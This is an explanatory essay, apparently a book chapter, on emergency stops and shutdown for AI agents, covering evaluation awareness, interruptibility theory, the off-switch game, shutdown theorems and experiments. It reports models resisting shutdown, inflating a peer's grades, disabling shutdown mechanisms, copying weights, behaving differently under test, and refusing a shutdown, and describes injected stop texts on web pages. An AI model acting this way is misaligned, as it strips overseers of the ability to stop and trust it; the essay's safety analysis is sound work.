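Current models are fairly good at telling evaluations from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 records of chats and agent sessions, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked 12 language models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months.

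A model may recognize more when asked directly than it notices unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked instead at the internal activations of six models with downloadable weights, meaning the numbers each model computes on the way to an answer. A simple calculation on these activations could separate benchmark questions from real users' messages better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The calculation may partly detect the style of benchmark questions, but a model's behaviour could depend on style alone. A tester who searches transcripts for remarks like "this looks like a drill" could therefore miss many cases in which a model has picked up signs of a test.

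*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to recognize a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. So a high d doesn't imply a high r, and an evaluator has to measure both.

There is some evidence that models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an extra line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little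 difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a couple of days' work that peralice calls very tentative, and cheating on a task is different from interfering with a stop. But if labelling a shutdown drill as a test had the same effect as the extra line had on Fable 5.2, the drill would hide about four-fifths of the failures.

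Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested is affecting its models' choices more often. It shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from the company's system card, which cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for including almost nothing about how the choices changed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the tests made the model look better or worse than it is.

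In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed the results, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

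If an AI behaved worse in shutdown tests than in real use, its owner would overestimate the danger, which is the safer error. But it would be unwise to count on this, because the purpose of a shutdown drill is unusually easy to guess, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that guessing the purpose of a test matters more than just knowing that it is a test.

Testers can try to make drills harder to recognize. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes simulated deployments in which models conclude they are being evaluated about as often as they do in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. An operator could similarly interrupt agents at random during ordinary work, without notice, and add every genuine stop to the record. OpenAI points out that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to models recognizing a test, but that outside evaluators generally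 can't get it because users' conversations are private. Serious emergencies are also rare, so drills have few real examples to imitate.

### Taking away the means to defeat the stop

Better drills make dr easier to measure but don't reduce it. Of the two factors, r is easier to reduce. A system that recognizes every real emergency can still stop, as long as nothing it does can affect the final element. If r is zero, the formula reduces to p, whatever the value of d.

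Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using the average probability of failure on demand for safety functions that operate independently of the control system. Their example is a storage tank whose overfill protection has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve. A fault in the ordinary controls can overfill the tank, but it can't hold the shutdown valve open. Replacing those controls with a learned controller wouldn't change the calculation, as long as the new controller had no more access to the valve than the old controls did.

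If p is as low as the cord's and the system recognizes every real demand, r must stay below about 0.0017 just to keep the total under twice its original value. Showing that by watching the system's behaviour would take about 1,800 passed tests, even if the system couldn't recognize tests.

Evidence that the stop will work therefore has to come mostly from inspecting what the controller can reach. That includes wires, networks and passwords, but also the operator, since a system that can talk someone out of pressing the button can prevent a stop without touching the circuit. Inspectors can also ask a skilled person to try to block the stop using only the controller's access. If the person fails, it matters much less what the controller would do with that access, although a more capable system might find a route the person missed.

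The separation can also develop hidden faults, such as the kind of network connection the Triton attackers used. Similarly, an office administrator might give an agent a password for one job and forget to revoke it.

Routine tests can find faults of that sort. A tester logs in with the agent's account, tries to change the stop, and checks that the attempt fails. A password check works the same way regardless of who is logging in or why, so λτ/2 applies to it. If such gaps appeared once every ten years and staff checked monthly, a gap would be open about 0.4% of the time. If the controller defeated the stop in every emergency during a gap, but couldn't use the gap to make a lasting change, the total probability of failure on demand would be about 0.006, roughly a ninth of the 0.052 in the example above.

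## What theory predicts of a system that learns about its own stop

A system that recognizes a real emergency defeats its stop only if it can interfere with the stop and gains something by doing so. Inspecting wires and passwords deals with the first condition. Theorists have mostly studied the second, and their conclusions depend on how the system learns, how sure it is of its objective, and how far ahead it plans.

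### How a stop enters the learner's estimates

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, a more important job, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it gets no reward. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, which nobody intended.

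Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for completing route A and 6 for completing route B, but on half of the trips along A an operator stops it midway and it earns 0. The robot estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates its estimates after every trip. Midway along A, it can continue, which is worth 10, or stand still, which is worth 0. A stop forces it to stand still.

Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates its estimate of the value of setting out on A using the action the robot actually took next. Say the estimate is 10, and each trip moves it a tenth of the way towards the new evidence. After a stopped trip it becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, which is 9. Over many trips it drifts towards 5, and once it falls below 6 the robot switches to B.

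Q-learning, also a standard algorithm, uses the value of the best action available at the midpoint, whatever the robot did there. For the same stopped trip, the calculation is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, which is still 10, so the robot keeps choosing A however often the operator stops it. Sarsa is called "on-policy" because it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including the stops. Q-learning is called "off-policy" because it can learn the value of different behaviour.

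The same arithmetic applies to worse responses than switching routes. Suppose the robot could wedge a cover over its stop button, and doing so reduced its reward by 1, so that route A yielded 9 on every trip. The Sarsa learner compares 9 with 5 and 6, and learns to cover the button. The Q-learner compares 9 with 10 and leaves the button alone. If covering the button didn't reduce the reward, the Q-learner would value both options at 10, so Q-learning removes the incentive to cover the button but doesn't add an incentive to leave it uncovered.

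It also has a price. The Q-learner really earns an average of 5 a trip on A while B would pay it 6.

### What "safely interruptible" means

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own policy for choosing actions with a fixed rule, such as "stand still" or "step back from the cliff". An agent is safely interruptible if its own choices still tend, in the long run, towards those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa meets it after a small change, in which the update following an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced.

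The proof requires the learner to try every action in every situation again and again. A stop that always works can prevent this, because the robot never finds out what lies beyond the point where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop fail some of the time, which would alarm a conveyor engineer. A press of the button takes effect only with a certain probability, which has to rise towards 1 as learning goes on. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that a press does nothing is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. After 100 visits, one press in ten still does nothing. Reducing that chance to 0.0017, the figure for the monthly-tested cord, would take about 350,000 visits.

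ISO requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, so this button would not comply on a real conveyor. A trainer could perhaps meet the condition in a simulator, where letting the robot keep running after a stop command harms no one. But the theorem describes how a system can learn despite interruptions, not how to design an emergency stop.

Intelligence alone doesn't imply that an agent will resist shutdown. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to resist, because shutdown lowers its expected reward, but "Safely Interruptible Agents" gives a counterexample. Orseau and Armstrong consider an idealized agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They prove that even this agent can be safely interruptible, in a slightly weaker sense.

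Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the on-policy and off-policy labels are a poor guide to whether ordinary training teaches an agent to take interruptions into account. The repaired Sarsa is still on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions. The result depends on whether the update uses the action the agent chose or the one that was carried out.

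They also examine methods, such as evolution strategies, that use only a run's total reward and keep whatever scored well. These methods give a system the full incentive to avoid being stopped. Training can favour behaviour that reduces the stop's effect, by hiding from the overseer or disabling the off switch beforehand, or that just avoids triggering the stop. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) similarly argues that where longer runs earn more reward, an agent may learn to disable the kill switch or the human operator, because either one prolongs the run.

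Developers commonly train language-model agents by scoring whole attempts and reinforcing whatever led to high scores. That training is closer to these reward-maximizing methods than to Q-learning, so the reassuring theorem does not cover most current AI agents.

### What to do with the stopped runs

A pull-cord cuts the power no matter which algorithm trained the speed controller. But every run it stops early leaves a record, and someone may later use that record for training.

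Even Q-learning depends on an accurate record of the actions taken. Its value for route A stayed at 10 because the record showed that the robot had stood still midway, so the update attributed the zero to standing still. A cord wired separately from the controller is more likely to stop the belt without the stop appearing in the controller's log. If the log shows only a command of 2.4 metres a second and no coal delivered, Q-learning attributes the zero to the speed command, and its estimate falls towards 5 just as Sarsa's did. A one-way signal from the switch to the log would prevent this mistake without giving the controller any access to the cord.

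Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that simply deleting the stopped runs is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose that rain would wreck the robot, for a penalty of 20, and that the operator stops every wet trip in time. Deleting the wet trips leaves only dry ones, so the learner values route A at 10, although it would average −5 without the operator. If the owner then removes the operator, the robot goes out in the rain. Langlois and Everitt raise the same concern about a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps it on the road in training but won't be there afterwards.

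*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) roughly summarizes a different remedy, which is to update the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The agent then learns nothing from a stopped run about either stops or danger. If the controller wrongly values a reckless speed at 10, its estimate is still 10 after a hundred pulls of the cord.

In the rain example, once the robot has learned what rain does to it, perhaps in a simulator, it has no reason to cover its stop button. With the button covered, route A would average −5, minus 1 for the cover, compared with 5 when the operator can step in. The stop and the reward conflict only when people stop the robot for a reason that the reward leaves out. Unfortunately, people often want a stop for such reasons, since nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

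### When being stopped is useful to the robot

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from that difficulty. Its robot has the goal of doing whatever is good for a particular human, but isn't certain what that is. The robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell the human about the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

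Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Switching off yields 0. A human who always judges correctly will allow the good plan and block the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision reveals whether the plan is good.

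This gives the robot a positive reason to keep the switch working, which Q-learning did not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any robot has this reason if it thinks its plan could be good or bad, however confident it is, as long as the human chooses rationally.

Real people make mistakes, and if the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting yields 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 that equals 2, the value of acting at once, and above 0.4 the robot does better by bypassing the switch. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, waiting is better only when the human is wrong less often than the robot's plan is.

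| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In the last row, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 by waiting for a perfect human, and loses by waiting for one who errs 2% of the time. If the robot is right to be that sure, bypassing the fallible human produces better results on average. But if its confidence is misplaced, it bypasses the human when people most need the switch.

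Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a more forgiving assumption, that people err mostly when little is at stake. They still find that the robot loses its incentive to let a person switch it off when the robot is confident and the person unreliable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

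A switch that goes off at random is no use to the robot. If the human decides whether to block a plan by tossing a coin, the robot's expected payoff from waiting is 1, which is less than it would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike. Accidental pulls of the cord are random in the same way, so they give both the robot and the staff less reason to respect the stop.

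A designer can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In the calculations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information about the objective. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting yields 5, but the robot could learn the objective for certain by reading the human's files. Disabling the switch, reading the files and then deciding would yield 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds private information to the model and shows that the robot can then have an incentive to avoid shutdown, because even a rational human who can't see what the robot sees will sometimes press the switch wrongly.

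How much of this applies to existing systems depends on whether they treat their objectives as uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that they mostly don't, and that agents normally have settled goals. It acknowledges a serious rival view from Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could make deference stable, but neither view has been proved.

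### Why patience and definite preferences cause trouble

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what follows if a system's choices are merely consistent in some ordinary ways. Here, saying that a system "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it reliably acts as if it does.

An agent near a shutdown button can leave it alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The theory assumes that this choice affects only whether the button is pressed. According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers that nobody press the button will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers that someone press it will try to cause one.

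The conditions sound harmless. The agent thinks at least one step ahead. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. It prefers a better chance of getting the outcome it favors, and it doesn't care how probability is divided between two outcomes it regards as equal. Finally, it doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself. Most of the later argument is about this last condition.

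The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second shows why a useful agent will rarely lack one. Suppose an agent discovers facts and can find from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Now suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one. Then it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, because any improvement to one side breaks a tie. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other and may have a reason to interfere with the button that decides between them.

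The proof needs one further condition, called completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

The third theorem concerns how much a patient agent will sacrifice to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, a modest requirement for a useful agent. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down tonight or spends tomorrow finding nothing and then shuts down. It then prefers no facts today and 101 tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a day's work to still be running tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

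An obvious response is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could verify the result. An agent can also keep a person from pressing the button by hiding what it is doing, making misleading arguments, offering promises, building a decoy button, or getting another agent to help. Training against each trick may produce a general aversion to tampering or only an aversion to those tricks, and nobody currently understands these systems well enough to tell which. Even a general aversion might be too weak to prevent tampering if the agent had enough to gain.

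### Being asked to stop changes the problem

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when its owner tells it to. The dog prefers in general to eat what it found, but prefers to drop it once its owner has given the command.

Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It also gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason to distinguish histories in which it obeyed from those in which it didn't, so such an agent no longer meets the condition about tampering. Thornley shows that perfect alignment would be hard to achieve, but Thorstad answers that ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe would take much more than imperfect alignment.

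Thorstad is also unpersuaded by a theorem of Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which implies that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that every objective consistent with the training is equally likely. If that were true, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones, but current models do apply such lessons to new cases.

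These are good objections to the view Thorstad is criticizing, that the theorems predict disaster, but they are less reassuring about a pull-cord. Somebody who stops an agent because it is deleting the wrong files may give no reason or emphatic warning, and a cord cuts the power before the agent can reconsider. The agent could only interfere earlier, while it is working normally and nobody has told it to stop, which is the situation Thornley's theorem describes. An agent that respects people's wishes might still leave the cord alone, because it can guess that they would object, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

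Thornley has explored another approach, which drops the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. The agent would have no preference between runs of different lengths, even if one were slightly improved, so it would have no reason to lengthen or shorten its run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between run lengths while still collecting as many coins as possible within each.

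Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learner presses it and collects both coins on the grid, while the neutral agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows without limit as more coins are put within reach of the longer run. This is a drawback for a robot that ought to recharge its own battery. It matters less if the agent can prolong the run only by interfering with the stop, because the owner wants the agent to leave the stop alone.

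### A system whose first aim is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving a system its own shutdown as its primary goal, and useful work as a secondary goal in case it fails at the first. A system too weak to shut itself down would do the useful work, while one much more capable than its makers expected would shut itself down, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had already discussed similar ideas.

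Conitzer proposes two nested containers. The system works in the inner one, which its makers deliberately build a little weak so that any dangerous ability is enough to get out. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside it, and an outer container, as strong as they can make it, surrounds both. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. A system that gained web access would then have no need to do anything else with it.

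Conitzer states four assumptions behind an informal proof that this would work. Every dangerous level of ability must lie above a level that is enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop making stronger systems.

Conitzer says that each assumption could fail. The makers may overlook a dangerous ability, or progress may skip the gap. A system trained to finish everything it starts might put off its shutdown until the second task is done. People may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner container and trying again, as the owner of an oversensitive cord might tie the switch in place. They may also come to depend on a system that works for years before it escapes.

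The most serious objection is that a system that wants to be shut down might do harm to bring it about. In Conitzer's extreme case, it blows up the world. On a conveyor, if inspectors pull the cord whenever the belt runs dangerously fast, a controller that seeks shutdown has a reason to run it dangerously fast. This is the other half of Thornley's first theorem, in which the agent tries to cause the button press. Conitzer proposes making the harmless exit easier than any harmful one, and making the ability to provoke or manipulate people enough to open the inner container. But a speed controller needs no special ability to frighten an inspector, since setting the speed is its job. It would need a harmless off button within easy reach, but it would then press that button and the conveyor would move no coal.

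The proposal fits better as an addition to a cord than as a replacement for one. Conitzer also presents it as one tool among several and warns against relying on it to push ahead.

### An incentive is not a route

These results do not show that a system can interfere with its stop. Thornley's theorems apply only where trying to prevent a press of the shutdown button makes a press less likely. If trying has no effect, the agent gains nothing by it, whatever its preferences or patience. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a system that people can always shut down. MuZero does not appear to know about being shut down and cannot prevent it.

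The strongest argument for a separate cord is that it doesn't require anyone to settle whether a model is uncertain about its objective, whether its preferences are complete, or which update rule trained it.

The best reply is that the system may still be able to influence the operator. For example, a controller that supplies the speed shown on the inspector's screen can make the inspector less likely to pull the cord. A separate speed sensor, wired to its own display, would prevent that. But there may be other ways to influence the operator that nobody has thought of, and the third theorem suggests that a patient agent would spend effort looking for them.

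Patience also weakens an assumption in the earlier password example, that the system couldn't use a gap in the separation to make a lasting change. An agent that plans only a few minutes ahead might never try, but one that plans months ahead could use a gap that lasted one afternoon to create itself a second account. The next month's check would find the original gap closed and report no problem. The check therefore has to cover every account that can alter the stop, including any created since the last check.

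## Experiments with AI systems that could interfere with a stop

In February 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog. The model had to patrol a room, using the dog's camera to see and sending movement commands. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

According to Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

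Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot interfered with the stop less often than the simulated one. Even if the physical robot's true rate of interference were 52%, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases about one time in seven.

### A button that only looked like a cord

The robot dog's stop button sent its signal through software that the model could change, so pressing it shut down the robot only if the code between them was still as the researchers had written it. A conveyor's emergency pull-cord stops the belt regardless of what the belt's controller does, though a visitor to the room would probably have taken the two for the same kind of device.

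The button was physical, but the model could edit the code that carried out the shutdown. Patrolling a room requires a camera and movement commands, not permission to edit that code. Without that permission, the model might have been just as inclined to prevent the shutdown, but it couldn't have done so through the code.

The result for explicit instructions fits this, because an instruction to allow shutdown is one more input to the model. It can make interference less likely without making it impossible.

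### Models that protect other models

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes how researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would also interfere with a stop meant for a different model. The model under test worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain, where it either graded another model's work or managed the server files that held the other model's weights. If it did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown. It learned about the other model and their past relationship from documents it came across during the task.

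*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested interfered with another model's shutdown at a significant rate. Some inflated the other model's grades to keep it above the threshold for shutdown, some disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some copied the other model's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. These are the most striking figures, not averages. The models also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative, though less strongly.

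Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. An operator can handle an open refusal more easily than a faked grade, because they at least know that the stop hasn't happened.

Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another model was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone. Tests that run agents one at a time can therefore easily miss this behaviour. At a 1% rate, it takes about 300 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with nine drills at 31%.

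Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The study lists several possible explanations, including role-playing, patterns copied from training data, an overgeneralized idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. The cause matters in practice because a model that was playing a part in a science-fiction plot might behave well in an ordinary office, whereas one that had learned to count shutting down a model as harm would apply that in any setting. The team repeated the invented weight-copying scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, programs that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

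### Do the invented scenarios matter?

Google DeepMind had published a more reassuring result in early March 2026. According to Kahn, earlier experiments in which models blackmailed people or schemed to avoid shutdown had mostly used prompts that stressed how important the assigned goal was. When DeepMind left that language out, the risk fell to almost nothing. DeepMind also found that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

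This is roughly what theory predicts, since a stop conflicts with a goal only to the extent that the system pursues the goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no language of that kind. The two findings are closer than they look, however, because Gemini 3 Pro's 1% when it was alone is also close to zero. DeepMind's result doesn't explain the jump to 31% when another model was present.

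Other researchers have run shutdown trials entirely in text. Perez judges that work on resistance to shutdown in general has made real progress but has not produced a robust solution.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a less theatrical test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what a model did next. The recordings came from two standard benchmarks and from developers' real working sessions. Seven models, six wordings of the request and ten cutting points per recording gave 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

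The seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the first benchmark, 3.6% on the second, and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Four of the models always complied in the developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark.

The models in the developers' sessions don't appear to have behaved well simply because the test was obvious. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Developers' sessions containing a stop request scored 0.79 on average, about the same as a reference set of genuine transcripts, at 0.81. The benchmark tests scored 0.95 and 0.98. Still, the developers' sessions had scored only 0.43 before the stop request was added, so the request itself makes a session look much more like a test.

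These results support DeepMind's view that resistance is uncommon in ordinary work, but they measure obedience, not tampering. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The test ends with the model's reply, and a reply of "terminate" doesn't show that any program stopped or stayed stopped.

Even a failure rate of 1.4%, or about one in 70, is poor for a stop. The rate for the pull-cord that staff test every month is one in 600. Some of the failures involved nothing like defiance. When told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

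The objection that the scenarios were invented is a good reason not to treat 52% or 99.7% as a forecast of what an office's agents will do next week. It is a weaker reason to leave a stop within an agent's reach, because emergencies are unusual too. A manager who writes that a job must be finished by morning, whatever happens, is using the goal-stressing language that DeepMind found to be rare, and someone may well want a stop on a night when that job is going wrong.

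### A stop that works only if the agent agrees

Biyani and colleagues found that every model disobeyed more often on at least one benchmark in runs without the signature check. On one benchmark, the disobedience rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. Most of the models that failed to comply carried on with the task without refusing or asking for more time.

Agents without a signature check can also obey fake stop orders. When Biyani and colleagues hid one in files that the agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did. A conveyor's cord can be open to anyone because only people on the walkway can reach it, but anyone who can put text in front of an agent can send it a stop order.

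Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tried to use that weakness as a safety device. Suppose the owner of a website discovers that somebody's agent is harvesting personal details from it. The owner can't reach the computer the agent runs on, but can put text on a page and hope that the agent reads it and stops. Their benchmark, KillBench, measures how often this works. It has 550 harmful requests of eight kinds, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for security holes, and it places the stopping text on the second page the agent visits. A run counts as a success if the agent stops as soon as it encounters the text, before doing any harm. The rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused the request before reaching the text.

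| Text on the page | Harmful runs stopped, on average | Harmless tasks completed (78.7% with no text) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard, wording found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning citing real statutes | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimized on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98.11%, for AutoGuard against an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images. But results differed widely between models. Over all four texts, agents using GPT-5.2 stopped 46.2% of the time and agents using Gemma4 stopped 8.9%.

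The text works worst against people who send out malicious agents, its intended targets, because they can easily tell their agents to ignore it. When Lee and colleagues gave the agents a standing instruction to ignore any stop signal on a page, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16.4% and the handwritten order's to 7.7%.

The texts also stop harmless agents, as the last column shows for GPT-5.2, the only model in that part of the study. AutoGuard does better than the handwritten order because its wording leads the agent to conclude, sometimes wrongly, that its task is illegitimate. It still reduces the number of tasks harmless agents complete by almost three-quarters. Lee and colleagues suggest that a site owner could limit the damage by putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms.

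Even these rates are optimistic, because KillBench ensures that the agent sees the text. If half of all real agents skipped the page or read only part of it, the average for AutoGuard would drop to about 24%. Each measured rate comes from a single run, and the study covers only agents that browse the web.

The website acts as the pull-cord, triggering the stop, and the agent has to carry it out. This might be useful when nobody can cut the agent's power, but an owner who can cut it has no reason to depend on the agent's compliance.

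### Controllers that come to rely on a safety filter

Robotics allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can put a safeguard where the controller can't alter it, train the controller with the safeguard active, and then switch the safeguard off.

The safeguard here is a safety filter, a program that sits between a learned controller and the motors. It checks every action the controller proposes and replaces any dangerous action with the nearest safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues published a related method, called shielding, in 2018. Because the filter is a fixed device that overrides a learned controller, it shows what training does to a controller that is repeatedly overridden. It differs from an emergency stop in that it acts automatically, many times a second, and doesn't latch.

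A common kind of filter limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle:

approach speed ≤ α × distance to the obstacle

If α is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.25 metres per second. If the controller proposes 3 metres per second when the robot is 2 metres away, the filter reduces that to 1 metre per second.

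In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter like this to train a simulated robot to cross a flat area full of obstacles. They tested the robot in 1,000 random layouts, with the filter on and off. They also tried adding a penalty to the reward whenever the filter intervened.

| How the controller was trained | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
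| No filter, no penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The controller trained with only the filter was nearly perfect while the filter stayed on, but without it did worse than a controller that had never had a filter.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason, called action aliasing. At 2 metres from the wall, the filter limits proposals of 1, 3 and 10 metres a second to 1 metre a second, so all three earn the same reward. Training therefore gives the controller no reason to prefer 1 to 10. If someone removes the filter, a controller that has learned to propose 10 metres a second reaches the wall in a fifth of a second.

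A filter that prevents every near-collision also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the controller never learns how to get out of one. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used a standard algorithm to train teams of simulated robots behind a safety filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

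One way to reduce this reliance is to penalise the controller more for larger corrections by the filter, so that 10 metres a second is penalised more than 3, and 3 more than 1. This worked well for Yang and colleagues' single robot, but when Gadipudi and colleagues tried it on small teams of robots that could sense only their surroundings, some teams still collided in up to 44% of episodes. Their own method trains the controller on the actions that the filter let through and to imitate the filter in thousands of made-up near-collisions. Robots trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. By the rule used for cord tests, the 95% upper bound on their collision rate is one in 600 episodes, in layouts like those they trained on. The method did worse when the robots could see the whole scene rather than just their surroundings, with collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

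The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting each result to the action the robot carried out, not the one the controller proposed. The same record-keeping problem arises when a cord's pulls don't appear in the controller's log.

### Leaving the filter on

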